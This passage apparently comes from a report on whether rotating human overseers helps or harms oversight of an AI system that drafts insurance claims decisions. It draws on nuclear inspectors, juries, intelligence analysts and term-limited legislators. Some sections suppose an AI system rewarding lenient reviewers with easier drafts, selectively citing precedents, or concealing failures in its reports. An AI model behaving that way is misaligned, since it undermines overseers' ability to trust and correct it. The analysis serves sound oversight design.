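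GAO reprinted the written criteria for judging NRC inspectors. Supervisors were to look for patterns, such as whether an inspector checked the operator's information independently, defended the operator against the NRC or followed up on incidents outside working hours. The criteria also counted hostility towards the operator as a loss of objectivity. An insurer could apply the same test to its claims reviewers, because a reviewer who rejects drafts out of dislike for the system judges them no better than one who approves everything.

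By 1997 the five-year limit was back. In *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), NRC staff told the commissioners that the policy appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective and had brought a fresh view to each plant. The paper gives detailed figures on experience and departures, but none on objectivity.

Those figures suggest that few inspectors stayed long enough for the limit to matter. In November 1997, ordinary residents had spent an average of 1.36 years at their current plant and senior residents 2.13 years. If everyone had served a full five years, with start dates spread evenly, the average would have been 2.5 years. In the 1997 financial year, 39 people left a programme of about 175, twice as many as three years earlier, and 17 of them left the NRC. If learning a plant takes one to two years, the average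 ordinary resident may still have been learning theirs.

Suppose, in the earlier model of skill, that an inspector reaches 95% of full skill after two years, which makes the learning time *a* eight months. The inspector then loses about 22% of the value of a three-year stay to learning, 13% of a five-year stay, 10% of a seven-year stay and 7% of a ten-year stay. Extending the limit from three years to five saves a good deal of expertise, but extending it from seven to ten saves little. The case for a ten-year limit therefore depends mostly on whether it persuades people to take the job and stay in it.

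In June 2025, NRC Commissioner Hanson voted for the staff's proposal because having to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). Hanson's comments don't discuss objectivity. The Commission gave the same reason in its decision, which Safford sent to the staff that September (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). It also ordered a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not of how it affects inspectors' judgment.

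The NRC staff asked about objectivity when they compared the NRC with other agencies, after the Commission called for more comparisons in August 2024. The NRC's *Benchmarking* reports that the Department of Energy sets no limit on how long its representatives stay at a nuclear site, and most stay at one site for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the agency most like the NRC, in 2022 dropped its guideline of three to five years. The Department of Agriculture has no limit for its food inspectors either, though most move on after about four years. The staff concluded that none of these agencies was worried about objectivity.

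This is evidence of what the agencies believe. The staff relied on interviews and policy documents, and did not compare the findings of inspectors who had served for different lengths of time. An agency whose inspectors had all adopted the operators' views might be the least worried about losing objectivity. The Safety Board's reasoning was also narrower than the staff's summary suggests. It judged objectivity a lower priority than keeping posts filled.

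The NRC could have learned much more from its own history. For more than four decades, its inspectors have served under different limits at dozens of plants and written reports on what they found. A researcher could compare what a new resident and a long-serving one report at the same plant, as Jin and Lee did with restaurants. Neither Callan's paper nor the benchmarking review contains such a comparison. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) listed an investigation into inconsistent guidance on how long residents stay and how they remain objective.

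Even so, the agency supplements the longer limit with other measures. Since June 2026, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) has applied the ten-year maximum to certain plants that handle nuclear fuel. It requires residents there to inspect another site for at least a week each year, expressly to keep them objective. GAO proposed something similar in 1983. A new inspector typically overlaps with the old one for about three months. Promotion at the same site doesn't restart the ten years, and former residents should not normally return to the same facility, even after working elsewhere.

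Bank supervisors in the United States also limit how long their staff stay with one institution. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. Under a 2004 federal law, a senior examiner who led the supervision of a bank for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency can't work for that bank for a year after leaving. This cooling-off period is necessary because rotation limits familiarity but doesn't stop a bank from rewarding an examiner's past leniency with a job.

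### What carries over to AI systems

When an AI system drafts claims decisions, Abbink's result applies mainly to the people around the system, because the system itself doesn't pay its reviewers. The developer's staff might offer a lenient reviewer a job, a conference invitation or just friendlier treatment, and they have less reason to do so if the reviewer will soon be gone. The same goes for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

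An AI system could in principle learn to return favours without anyone intending it. If it remembers each reviewer and its training rewards approvals, it might write shorter, easier drafts for those who approve quickly and long, tedious ones for those who object. Leniency would then make a reviewer's work easier. Rotation would break this link only if the system's memory were tied to the person rather than the post. Otherwise, a new reviewer would get the same treatment as the previous one. Clearing the memory would be easier than replacing the reviewer. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI systems return favours in this way.

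The threat of a successor can work even when the party overseen is a machine, because it requires only an overseer who cares about their reputation, a record of past decisions and someone who will check it. The loan officers, though, had a strong motive to hide bad news because they had helped to make the loans. A claims reviewer who only approves or rejects drafts has less to protect, unless an approval has already led to a bad payment.

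Fresh attention depends least on who or what the overseer is checking, so the restaurant results may carry over most directly. But the timing could be very different, because a restaurant inspector's second visit comes after a gap, while a claims reviewer reads drafts all day. If attention dulls with the number of times a person has seen similar work, a new reviewer's freshness might last only days.

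Rotation might also help if the system has learned what its reviewers overlook. A restaurant can adapt to one inspector's habits, and a system trained on the verdicts of twelve reviewers can adapt to the habits they share. A newcomer who checks different things would catch mistakes that the system had learned to make because the other reviewers missed them. This advantage would shrink as the newcomer's verdicts entered the training data, and there would be no advantage if the insurer had taught the newcomer to check exactly what the other eleven do.

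## Jurors: people who serve once

A jury is nearly the most extreme form of rotation. A court draws citizens by lot, and they hear one case or a few and then go home. The insurer could copy this by giving its most important claims to people who will read the system's drafts only that one time.

### Short service and the lottery

Jury service protects a verdict in three ways. Jurors leave before anyone has had long to change how they think. Nobody knows who the jurors will be early enough to bribe or persuade them. After the trial, they return to jobs that don't depend on the verdict.

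Only short service stops influence from building up. Jurors' identities stay unknown only if they are drawn at random shortly before the hearing. If a court published its list a year ahead, a defendant's friends could find the jurors, however briefly they would serve. Jurors lack a career stake mostly because they serve briefly and come from outside the profession. A lottery among bank examiners would hide who would examine a particular bank, but the examiner it picked could still hope for a job there. Bagg (2022), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, argues for using randomly selected citizens to check officials' decisions for signs of capture, but he expects that randomly selected legislators who served for years would build political careers like anyone else.

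The lottery also prevents anyone from choosing a lenient overseer, which short terms alone don't do. Bagg borrows Peter Stone's argument that any procedure that allows people to be selected for good reasons also allows them to be selected for bad ones, while a lottery excludes both. However, the insurer could no longer pick its most capable people.

Classical Athens chose its jurors by lot, but they served for a year. Each year's pool of 6,000 jurors could turn up on any of the roughly 200 days when the courts sat. Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, describes how officials drew jurors' tickets from chests on the day and then assigned each juror to a court by lot, so that nobody could gather jurors of his choice in one court. The man who hung up the tickets was also chosen by lot, in case someone who held the job permanently tampered with the results. Litigants therefore could not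 know that morning which jurors to bribe, though a juror could still become as set in his ways over the year as any official.

English special juries had neither protection, although each trial was short. In *The Elements of the Art of Packing, as Applied to Special Juries* (1821), Bentham described finding "a standing body of assessors" where he had assumed that courts assembled a new jury for every case. Government lawyers trained and paid these jurors and could drop them without explanation, so a juror who wanted more work had a reason to please the lawyers. Bentham was campaigning against the practice, so his account is one-sided, but it shows why limiting the length of each case isn't enough if the same people can come back.

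A lottery can't correct a biased pool either. In Sweden, political parties appoint lay judges, and the court in Gothenburg assigns them to cases at random. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2015), in *Politics in the Courtroom*, found that convictions in cases with a female victim rose markedly when lay judges from the far-left party were drawn. Lay judges from the far left and far right also moved more centrist colleagues towards their own positions. If an AI developer supplied the names for the insurer's lottery, drawing them at random would not make the panel independent.

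### Whether experience hardens jurors

Many American trial lawyers believe that jurors who have served before are more likely to convict. If they are right, even a few weeks in the role changes people's judgment, which is a reason to use each juror only once.

Ronald Dillehay and Michael Nietzel studied jurors' experience and verdicts in all 175 criminal trials held in 1973 in the circuit court of Fayette County, Kentucky, where jurors were on call for a month at a time. Juries with more experienced members were more likely to convict, with a correlation of 0.23. They found no sign that the court kept using jurors who had convicted in their first trial, which would have produced the same pattern even if serving didn't change jurors. In Salt Lake County, Utah, Werner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 across 206 trials, and features of the case, such as whether the defendant testified,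 predicted the verdict much better. The two results are compatible, and pooling them gives a correlation of about 0.15, which would account for about 2% of the variation in verdicts.

Chastain's *The Effect of Jury Experience on Jury Verdicts* found no relationship between the two in an Arkansas district in 1978 and 1979. The judges there had a form of term limits. One excused jurors after they had served ten times, and nobody who had finished their service could return for two years. The most experienced juries convicted in 13 of 15 trials (87%) and the least experienced in 34 of 44 (77%). That gap could easily be chance, but with so few trials, the study could also have missed a true difference of 20 or even 30 percentage points.

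The order of trials might also have hidden an effect of experience. A former prosecutor told Chastain that his office tried to begin each court session with cases it was almost sure to win, because it thought new jurors were more open to the defence. Experienced jurors would then have heard the weaker cases, and equal conviction rates would mean that they had become harsher. In a court that scheduled its strongest cases last, experience would seem to make jurors harsher than it really did. None of these studies randomly assigned new and experienced jurors to cases.

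Experience may affect sentences more than verdicts. Himelein, Nietzel and Dillehay (1991), in *Effects of Prior Juror Experience on Jury Sentencing*, studied 143 trials in a court where jurors served for 30 days and also chose the sentence. More experienced juries gave harsher sentences. The researchers suggest this was because jurors had grown more sceptical of defendants and had dealt repeatedly with the same judges and prosecutors. If so, jurors were mildly captured within a month, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

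Laboratory experiments can control who hears which case, but their verdicts have no real consequences. Norbert Kerr had mock jurors judge nine armed robberies in a row and found that experience made no difference. Kerr, Harmon and Graves later varied the strength of the earlier cases in *Independence of Multiple Verdicts by Jurors and Juries* (1982). People who first saw strong prosecution cases were less likely to convict in a middling case than people who first saw weak ones. Court records of 40 close trials showed a similar pattern.

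So experience may change what jurors compare a case with, not just make them harsher. If the same thing happens to claims reviewers, a reviewer who has seen mostly terrible drafts will approve a mediocre one that a reviewer used to excellent drafts would reject. These effects could cancel out in an average over all reviewers, and the insurer would then wrongly conclude that experience had no effect.

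### One verdict and the next

*Path dependency in jury decision making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) is a much larger study of juries that judged case after case. It analysed more than 27,000 verdicts that over 900 juries reached between 1751 and 1808 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each jury heard an average of 42 trials. Juries convicted the next defendant 69% of the time after a conviction and 59% of the time after an acquittal.

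Runs of convictions could occur without one verdict affecting the next if some juries were stricter than others, or if similar cases came up together. To test for this, Bindler and Hjalmarsson compared verdicts within the same jury, took account of the offence and other features of the case, and checked whether the order of cases looked random, which it did for the vast majority of juries. A guilty verdict still raised the chance of another by 6.7% to 14.1%, or roughly four to nine percentage points. The range is wide because one of their methods probably understates the effect and the other probably overstates it, as they explain in Microeconomic Insights' *Jury verdicts*.

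They think juries were trying to be consistent, since the effect was strongest when two similar cases came one after the other. A gruesome case might also have affected the jury's mood during the next one. A hot courtroom or some other condition that lasted all day is a less likely explanation, because only the most recent verdict mattered.

This influence was present throughout a jury's sitting without building up, and it was no weaker or stronger on juries with more experienced members. A term limit would therefore do little to reduce it. If each jury had heard ten cases instead of 42, nine of the ten would still have followed another case. Only juries that hear a single case avoid the effect completely, but they have nothing to compare that case with, so two juries may treat identical defendants very differently. The insurer could more cheaply arrange each reviewer's queue so that similar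 claims don't come up together.

The Old Bailey juries tended to repeat their last verdict, whereas Kerr and colleagues found that a strong case made the next one look weaker. This may be because Kerr and colleagues looked at close cases, or because an Old Bailey jury got through its 42 trials in a few days. Either way, an overseer doesn't need to serve for years before earlier cases can affect their judgment.

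### What jurors miss

*Jury Decision Making*, a review of the research, argues that juries generally weigh evidence and apply the law well. But jurors don't always do what the court asks. Bowers and colleagues studied 916 people who had served on juries in American death-penalty cases, where jurors must decide guilt before they consider the punishment. Many decided on guilt too early, some while the prosecution was still presenting its evidence. Those who decided early on a death sentence were also more likely to argue for it while the jury was supposed to be discussing only guilt.

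Jurors also miss part of what they hear. *Speaking Rights* reports that letting them take notes and submit questions to witnesses can significantly improve their understanding and recall. *A Jury of One* notes that a jury's first vote is strongly related to its final verdict, so discussion may not make up for a poor grasp of the evidence.

According to *Understanding the effects of jury service on jurors' trust in courts* (2024), earlier research established that jurors who deliberate on a case come to see the courts more favourably, even though they serve only briefly. Jurors may have good reasons for this change of view, but a company that invited citizens in for a day to check its AI system might win their goodwill in the same way.

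Random selection also makes outcomes depend on who is drawn. *The Role of Age in Jury Selection and Trial Outcomes* used chance differences between jury pools in more than 700 Florida felony trials and found that older jurors were significantly more likely to convict. Hoekstra and Street (2021), in *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates*, estimated that adding one juror of the defendant's gender lowered convictions on drug charges by 30 percentage points, but found no such effect for other charges.

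### A fresh panel of seven

Suppose the insurer sends its most important decisions to panels of seven members of the public, who each serve for one day and hear one case. Its twelve reviewers read about 132,000 drafts a year. If one draft in a thousand goes to a panel, the insurer needs 132 panels and 924 people a year. Together they would work about a third as many days as the twelve reviewers. That is practical for rare decisions, but sending every draft to a panel would take more than 900,000 people a year.

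How much a panel could understand depends on the question. Suppose the system proposes to refuse a large fire claim because the building had stood empty for longer than the policy allows. In a six-hour day, the panel could spend an hour learning the rules, two hours hearing the arguments, an hour asking questions and two hours discussing the case. Most people can judge whether to believe a witness who says they saw lights in the windows, without knowing how the system works.

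Now suppose the panel has to decide whether to put a new version of the system into use. It could read 36 drafts in a day, at ten minutes each. If the new version makes a serious mistake in 1% of drafts, there is a 70% chance that none of the 36 contains one. The panel would have to rely on somebody's summary of thousands of test results, and it couldn't tell whether the tests had covered the right kinds of claim. In the earlier model, where learning the job takes about three months, one day gives a newcomer 2% of full skill. A one-day panel is useful only for questions that people can answer mostly with what they already know.

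A panel of seven is also small enough for chance to affect the decision. If 60% of the public would refuse the fire claim after hearing the evidence, a majority of a randomly drawn panel would still vote to pay it 29% of the time. Athens avoided most of this problem by using juries of 201 or more.

Somebody also has to brief the panel. The insurer's claims staff know the file, but the insurer saves money by refusing the claim. The developer knows the system but wants to keep the insurer as a customer. The system could answer the panel's questions, but a single conversation with an AI system can shift people's views, so serving for only a day would not protect jurors from its influence.

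The same few people would probably brief all 132 panels. If they always left out the same awkward fact, a long-serving reviewer might notice, but a panel that heard only one case would not. Bagg, writing about proposals to replace legislators with randomly selected citizens, warns that if the task is complicated, shortening the term makes citizens depend more on whoever frames the questions for them. Anyone who wanted to sway the insurer's decisions could ignore the panels and try to influence the briefers.

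### Judging between two prepared sides

Bagg proposes giving citizens a narrower job, on "citizen oversight juries" that would sit for a few days or weeks at most. Each jury would hear an advocate for each side, then answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether an official's ruling favoured a private company at the public's expense. Jurors would know that both advocates were partisan, so neither could pass off a biased account as neutral. They would need to decide only whether one side had proved its case, not which policy was right.

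This works well for the fire claim because the claimant has a strong reason to find faults in the system's draft and the insurer has a strong reason to defend it. But the claimant also needs access to the file and someone who can interpret it, which the insurer might have to pay for. If the insurer's advocate has an AI system to prepare the arguments and the claimant does not, the panel may be judging the quality of the preparation rather than the merits of the claim.

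The new version of the system is harder to put on trial, because the developer would argue for it but no claimant yet knows that it will treat them badly. The insurer could pay a team to argue against every new version and give the team full access to the system and enough time to test it. Its members would need to know the system well, and they would face the same slow influences as any other long-serving overseer. The panel could still help, because the team would have to defend its objections to people with no stake in the outcome.

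Hearing from two prepared sides also doesn't help when neither has noticed the mistake. Bagg suggests that some reviews could start automatically, for example whenever a government contract exceeds a certain value. The insurer could send every refusal above a certain amount to a panel. That would catch large mistakes but miss a small underpayment repeated across thousands of claims, because no single claim would be worth a hearing and only someone who reads the drafts every day would find the pattern.

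## Fresh eyes against lost expertise

Intelligence agencies need analysts who know a country well, but they also want people who can look at it afresh. They often move staff between countries or subjects. The CIA's 2004 web page *Directorate of Intelligence* lists an analyst's options as including an assignment in a different subject, an embassy tour and full-time language study. The agency offered these moves to deepen expertise, not to keep analysts independent, but writers on intelligence have thought hard about what newcomers notice and what knowledge agencies lose when experts leave.

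### What a newcomer can see

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, makes the best-known argument for fresh eyes in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He argues that people form an expectation from very little information and then fit what they see next into it. Gradual change is especially hard to notice, because each new piece of information differs only slightly from what the person already believes. An analyst who is new to a country may therefore notice something that colleagues have overlooked for ten years.

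Heuer illustrates this with a series of drawings in which a man gradually changes into a woman. People who see only one particular drawing from the middle of the series are equally likely to call it a man or a woman. Those who start at the man's end keep seeing a man long after a fresh observer would see a woman, and those who start at the other end make the opposite mistake. In another experiment, researchers took blurred photographs of ordinary things, such as a dog on grass, and slowly brought them into focus. The more blurred a picture was at first, and the longer people had looked at it, the sharper it had to become before they recognised it. Heuer suggests that an analyst who follows a problem from its first confusing signs may be at a disadvantage compared with someone who arrives later, when the evidence is better.

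Warning people about the problem only partly helps. When researchers flashed playing cards on a screen and included some red spades and black hearts, people identified the odd cards more slowly and less accurately than the normal ones. They improved once they knew such cards existed, but never did as well as with normal cards.

These experiments tested perception over a few minutes, and Heuer gives no count of how often newcomers to a subject turn out to be right. He says in the preface that he chose the findings that seemed most relevant to analysts. His clearest real case is German reunification, when some specialists on Germany were slow to accept how much was changing and supervisors with more general knowledge had to prod them. This is evidence for a fresh look but not for rotation, because the agency got the fresh look without replacing the specialists.

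A claims reviewer could miss a gradual change in the same way. If each of twelve updates to the AI system lowered its offers for water damage by 0.5%, they would end up about 6% lower. A reviewer who was there throughout might accept every step. A newcomer who never saw the original offers would notice the drop only if they knew from other work what such repairs cost. The people who looked at a single drawing already knew what men and women look like. An experienced claims handler has a similar standard to judge by, but a trainee who learned the work from the system's own drafts does not. The insurer could also detect the drop without new reviewers by comparing this year's offers with those from three years ago.

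### What leaves with a veteran

Rob Johnston, an anthropologist, studied American intelligence analysts through hundreds of interviews and about two years of observation. In *Reducing Analytic Error* (2003), he describes what he calls a paradox of expertise. Experts recognise patterns that novices miss, make fewer mistakes and are better at noticing when they lack information they need. But their predictions are seldom as accurate as those from a simple statistical table. Johnston cites more than two hundred experiments over about seventy years in which experts given the same data as a statistical model generally did no better than the model.

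Johnston thinks both results have the same cause. People become experts by spending years on one narrow subject, which teaches them its patterns but draws their attention away from everything else. In his hypothetical example, an economist who sees a country investing in infrastructure, chemical supplies and research may fit this into a familiar spending pattern, when a chemist would have seen something more important in the same figures. He recommends that experts work with colleagues from other fields and with specialists in analytical methods, which again gives a fresh look without replacing anyone.

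The paradox suggests that rotation would weaken some kinds of AI oversight more than others. Finding a mistake in a draft depends mostly on recognising patterns, so an experienced reviewer should have a clear advantage. Judging how a new version of the system will behave in untested cases is closer to forecasting, where long experience seems to help less.

Johnston also reports that a trainee radiologist reads about 12,000 cases a year and has stored about 48,000 in memory after four years. At 11,000 drafts a year, each of the insurer's reviewers would need more than four years to see as many, and would see only 33,000 in a three-year term. In Statecraft's *How to Be a Good Intelligence Analyst*, a 2025 interview, Johnston gave a much lower figure, saying that analysts get better after roughly 10,000 cases. A reviewer would reach that in eleven months. Neither figure is an estimate for overseers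 of AI, but the gap between them shows how hard it is to estimate the learning time in the earlier model.

Replacing an expert is harder because experts often can't explain what they know. Johnston told Statecraft that the CIA's best analysts found it very hard to describe how they worked. In his fieldwork, he found that analysts learned many of their methods from mentors and that agencies rarely wrote these methods down or tested them, so the knowledge could disappear when an analyst retired.

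The loss is greatest where few people do the work. Johnston recalled that the CIA once had only half of a full-time position assigned to Tunisia, where protests in 2010 set off the Arab Spring. Moving that person would have removed all the agency's current expertise on the country. The insurer loses much less when it replaces one reviewer out of twelve, but only one of the twelve might understand marine insurance.

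Johnston also sees value in newcomers. He said that novices would try anything because nobody had told them they couldn't, and that managers therefore struggled to find the right balance of new and experienced people in a team. His study includes no experiment comparing different balances, so it doesn't show which is right.

### Forecasts by senior and junior analysts

No published study appears to have measured how rotating analysts affects intelligence forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from comparing people with different amounts of experience. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The unit gave each forecast a numerical probability, and subject experts later checked the outcomes.

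Senior analysts were better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. If one event that happened and one that didn't were picked at random from the unit's forecasts, senior analysts would have given the higher probability to the event that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91% of the time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), and junior analysts put such pairs in the wrong order nearly twice as often. Both groups did well, and both tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified.

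But seniority doesn't measure time spent on one subject, since a senior analyst might have moved between countries several times. Agencies may also promote people because they forecast well. Mandel and Barnes compared senior with junior analysts and easy with hard forecasts separately, so senior analysts may have done better partly because they had easier questions. The results suggest that filling posts with inexperienced people would reduce accuracy somewhat, but they don't show that moving an experienced analyst to a new country would do the same.

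Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock comes closer to that question. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his work, reports that experts with an average of twelve years in their field forecast better than undergraduates but only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Experts were no more accurate when they had more years of experience or were forecasting within their own field. If the same is true of intelligence analysts, an agency could move an experienced analyst to a new subject without losing much forecasting accuracy.

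The two studies reached different conclusions about experience, perhaps because they tested different kinds of forecasts. The forecasts of Tetlock's experts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes at best, while the intelligence forecasts explained 76%. Mandel and Barnes took their forecasts from working reports, which included some fairly safe ones, such as a judgment that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. Experience may also matter more inside an agency, where senior analysts know which sources to trust.

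Studies comparing skilled general forecasters with specialists don't settle the matter either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds that much of this research is weak, and that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well in the best study. It also corrects a popular claim that the best amateur forecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Part of that lead came from a better method of combining the amateurs' forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, they did about equally well.

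Agencies could easily collect better evidence if they tracked forecast accuracy. They could compare each analyst's accuracy before and after a move, and the accuracy of forecasts on a country before and after its analyst changed. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, say that many people in the field resist such measurement and would rather have reviewers critique the reports. As a result, agencies have rotated analysts for decades without learning how rotation affects the analysts' judgment.

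### Who gained when legislators had to leave

Rotation can also shift power. If only one side of a relationship rotates its people, the other may end up knowing more about their shared business and getting its way more often. American state legislatures provide the best test. In the early 1990s, 21 states adopted limits on how long a legislator could serve, mostly between six and twelve years. Supporters hoped to replace career politicians with people closer to the public.

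The political scientists John Carey, Richard Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all fifty states in 2002 and reported the results in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006). Term limits had hardly changed what kind of people won office. But legislators in states with limits reported that governors and government agencies had more influence over what the legislature did, and that their own party leaders and committee chairs had less. Term limits therefore seem to have strengthened the agencies that legislatures are supposed to oversee.

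Such a survey measures what legislators believe about influence, and newcomers may misjudge it. States with term limits also differ from the rest in other ways, since most of them let voters pass laws directly by ballot. Thad Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) looked instead at what legislatures did. It compared states with and without term limits and found that legislatures with limits lost influence to governors in budget negotiations and produced fewer innovative policies.

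Lost knowledge is one explanation. A legislator who has read ten budgets knows which figures an agency tends to inflate, while one who has read two has to ask somebody, often the agency itself. But this explains the agencies' gains better than the governors'. Many governors have term limits too, so they don't simply outlast the legislature. A governor can veto bills, controls a large staff and can take a position without winning a vote among colleagues, and these powers matter more when the legislature has weak leaders. Part of the shift would therefore have happened even if every new legislator had arrived fully informed.

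### If the AI system keeps the records

An AI system that drafts claims decisions could become the party that stays. It has no veto over the insurer, but it may be the easiest place to find out what the insurer decided in the past. The argument that rotation would then increase its influence has four premises:

1. A new reviewer needs to know how the insurer has handled similar cases.
2. The people who decided those cases have left, so the reviewer asks the AI system.
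3. The system's account of the past is sometimes wrong or leaves out something important.
4. A new reviewer is less likely than a long-serving one to notice.

Suppose the insurer once decided to pay late claims if the claimant had been in hospital. Two years later, a new reviewer gets such a claim and asks the system what the usual practice is. It replies that the insurer refuses late claims, which is true of most of them. The reviewer refuses the claim, and the refusal goes into the records, where the next person who asks will find it as a precedent. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having any interest in the outcome.

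New reviewers need to know about past cases, because claimants with the same problem should get the same answer. Whether they have to ask the system depends on how quickly their colleagues leave. If the insurer replaces one reviewer every three months, six of the twelve who took part in the decision about hospital patients will still be there after eighteen months, and none after three years. If it replaced all twelve on the same day, none of the new reviewers would remember the decision. Staggered replacement therefore only delays the loss of this knowledge, unless each group of reviewers tells the next about the decision.

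The system's account could easily be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave reasons that hadn't driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed their failures. They recommend checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log. A summary of past decisions could mislead more subtly if the insurer trained the system on reviewers' approvals, because the system might learn to mention the precedents that make its current draft look reasonable. This seems plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on reviewers who have recently taken over.

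One way of preserving expertise might make the dependence worse. Johnston suggested to Statecraft that agencies could train language models on each analyst's decisions, so that colleagues could consult the model after the analyst had retired or fallen ill. He warned that such a model would need regular correction. The danger for the insurer is using the same AI system to write drafts and to answer for a former reviewer. A new reviewer would then ask the system what their predecessor would have thought of its own draft, and could not easily tell if the answer was wrong.

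The developer's employees may also stay while the reviewers change. An engineer who has supported the system for six years will know more about its history than anyone at the insurer, so new reviewers will go to the engineer for help. Their reliance on the engineer is closer to what happened in the legislatures, because the engineer does have an interest in how they judge the system.

### How newcomers respond to wrong suggestions

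The argument also depends on newcomers being easier to mislead. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious each image looks. Each X-ray came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

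| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss this difference. If the insurer's reviewers performed like these radiologists and 1% of the system's drafts were wrong, newcomers would reach the right answer 79.1% of the time and veterans 81.9%, a gap of under three percentage points. On the wrong drafts, where oversight matters most, the gap would be 26 points.

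On the same assumption, a team of twelve veterans would correct 45.5% of the wrong drafts. Replacing one veteran with a newcomer would lower the rate to 43.4%. If newcomers took a year to become as good as veterans, the team would always have four newcomers and its rate would be 36.9%. They could take even longer, since the moderately experienced radiologists did only five points better than the beginners.

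But these beginners were new to reading breast X-rays, not just to the AI system. A replacement with as much claims experience as the insurer's first twelve reviewers would be new only to the system and its drafts. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against replacing experienced people with trainees, but a much weaker one against replacing one experienced person with another. The most experienced group also had only five radiologists, so its true advantage could be smaller or larger than the experiment found.

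A larger study found no such simple pattern. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), by Feiyang Yu, Alex Moehring and colleagues, examined how 140 radiologists used AI help with chest X-rays. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how much AI helped or harmed a radiologist's work. Wrong AI predictions did make radiologists less accurate overall. The study used a real AI system's output, while Dratsch and colleagues planted errors, which experts may spot more easily than a real system's mistakes.

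Experts also over-rely on AI. Even the very experienced radiologists in the breast X-ray study gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Philipp Tschandl and colleagues reported in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) that good AI advice helped the least experienced clinicians most, but faulty advice misled clinicians at every level, including experts. General training about AI doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance. In a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI scored about 73% on diagnostic cases when some of the AI's advice contained deliberate errors. Doctors whose AI advice had no deliberate errors scored about 85%.

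According to Mitchell and colleagues, experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI in work slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Rotation puts people in a similar position. A motor claims specialist who moves to household claims knows enough to feel confident but may not know which details of a burst pipe claim are suspicious. The specialist might do worse than a cautious trainee on some drafts, although no study in this group compares the two.

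Together, these experiments make the fourth premise likely if rotation brings in people who are new to the subject, but leave it uncertain for newcomers who already know the subject well. None of the experiments tested the situation the argument depends on, in which reviewers ask an AI system about past decisions and must judge whether its answer is true.

### Keeping the knowledge while moving the people

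Supporters of rotation can reply that the insurer, unlike a state legislature, can decide who keeps the records. It can also decide how much a new reviewer learns from colleagues before working alone. These measures cost money, but they don't require the insurer to keep the same twelve people.

The simplest way to preserve expertise is to have reviewers overlap. If one reviewer changed every three months and each newcomer worked beside the departing reviewer for three months, the insurer would always employ thirteen people instead of twelve, which would raise its staff costs by about 8%. A one-month overlap would raise them by about 3%. Going through difficult files together would let the newcomer pick up knowledge that the veteran can't put into words, but the newcomer would probably pick up some of the veteran's habits too.

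Written records last longer than overlap, but they must be short enough to use. If each of the twelve reviewers wrote one note a week about a difficult decision, they would produce nearly 1,600 notes over three years. At five minutes each, a newcomer would need more than three working weeks to read them. Most would ask the AI system for a summary instead, and would depend on it again. The insurer would do better to keep a short list of the decisions that set a precedent, such as the one about hospital patients, and have a reviewer update it. Each entry should link to the original file, so that anyone who uses the system to search the list can check its answer.

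New reviewers could also record their own view before they see the system's suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because an early suggestion tends to pull people's judgment towards it. It also gives newcomers practice at working out a settlement unaided. Because it takes longer than reading a draft, the insurer might require it for every file in a reviewer's first month and for a random sample afterwards.

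Moving people between posts preserves more skill than hiring from outside, as long as the posts really are similar. Johnston points out that a chess master who has never played poker is a poker novice, even though both are games. A reviewer who moves from motor claims to household claims keeps most of what they know, but one who moves to medical claims may have to start again. Tetlock's results suggest that experienced people lose little forecasting accuracy outside their field, but a reviewer's work depends more on recognising patterns. The insurer should therefore expect some loss and pair reviewers with a specialist when they first move.

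The insurer could also keep two or three former reviewers who know the system's history. They could maintain the list of precedents, investigate unusual mistakes and answer questions that newcomers would otherwise have to take to the system or its developer. Long exposure might have changed their judgment too, but they would no longer approve drafts or decide claims, and their verdicts would no longer train the next version.

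## What newcomers inherit and what all overseers share

A new reviewer who learns the job from a veteran may also learn the veteran's mistakes. A reviewer who never meets the old team may have picked up the same mistakes from AI systems elsewhere. Either way, the team's judgment can stay distorted long after the people who first distorted it have left.

### A false norm that outlived its authors

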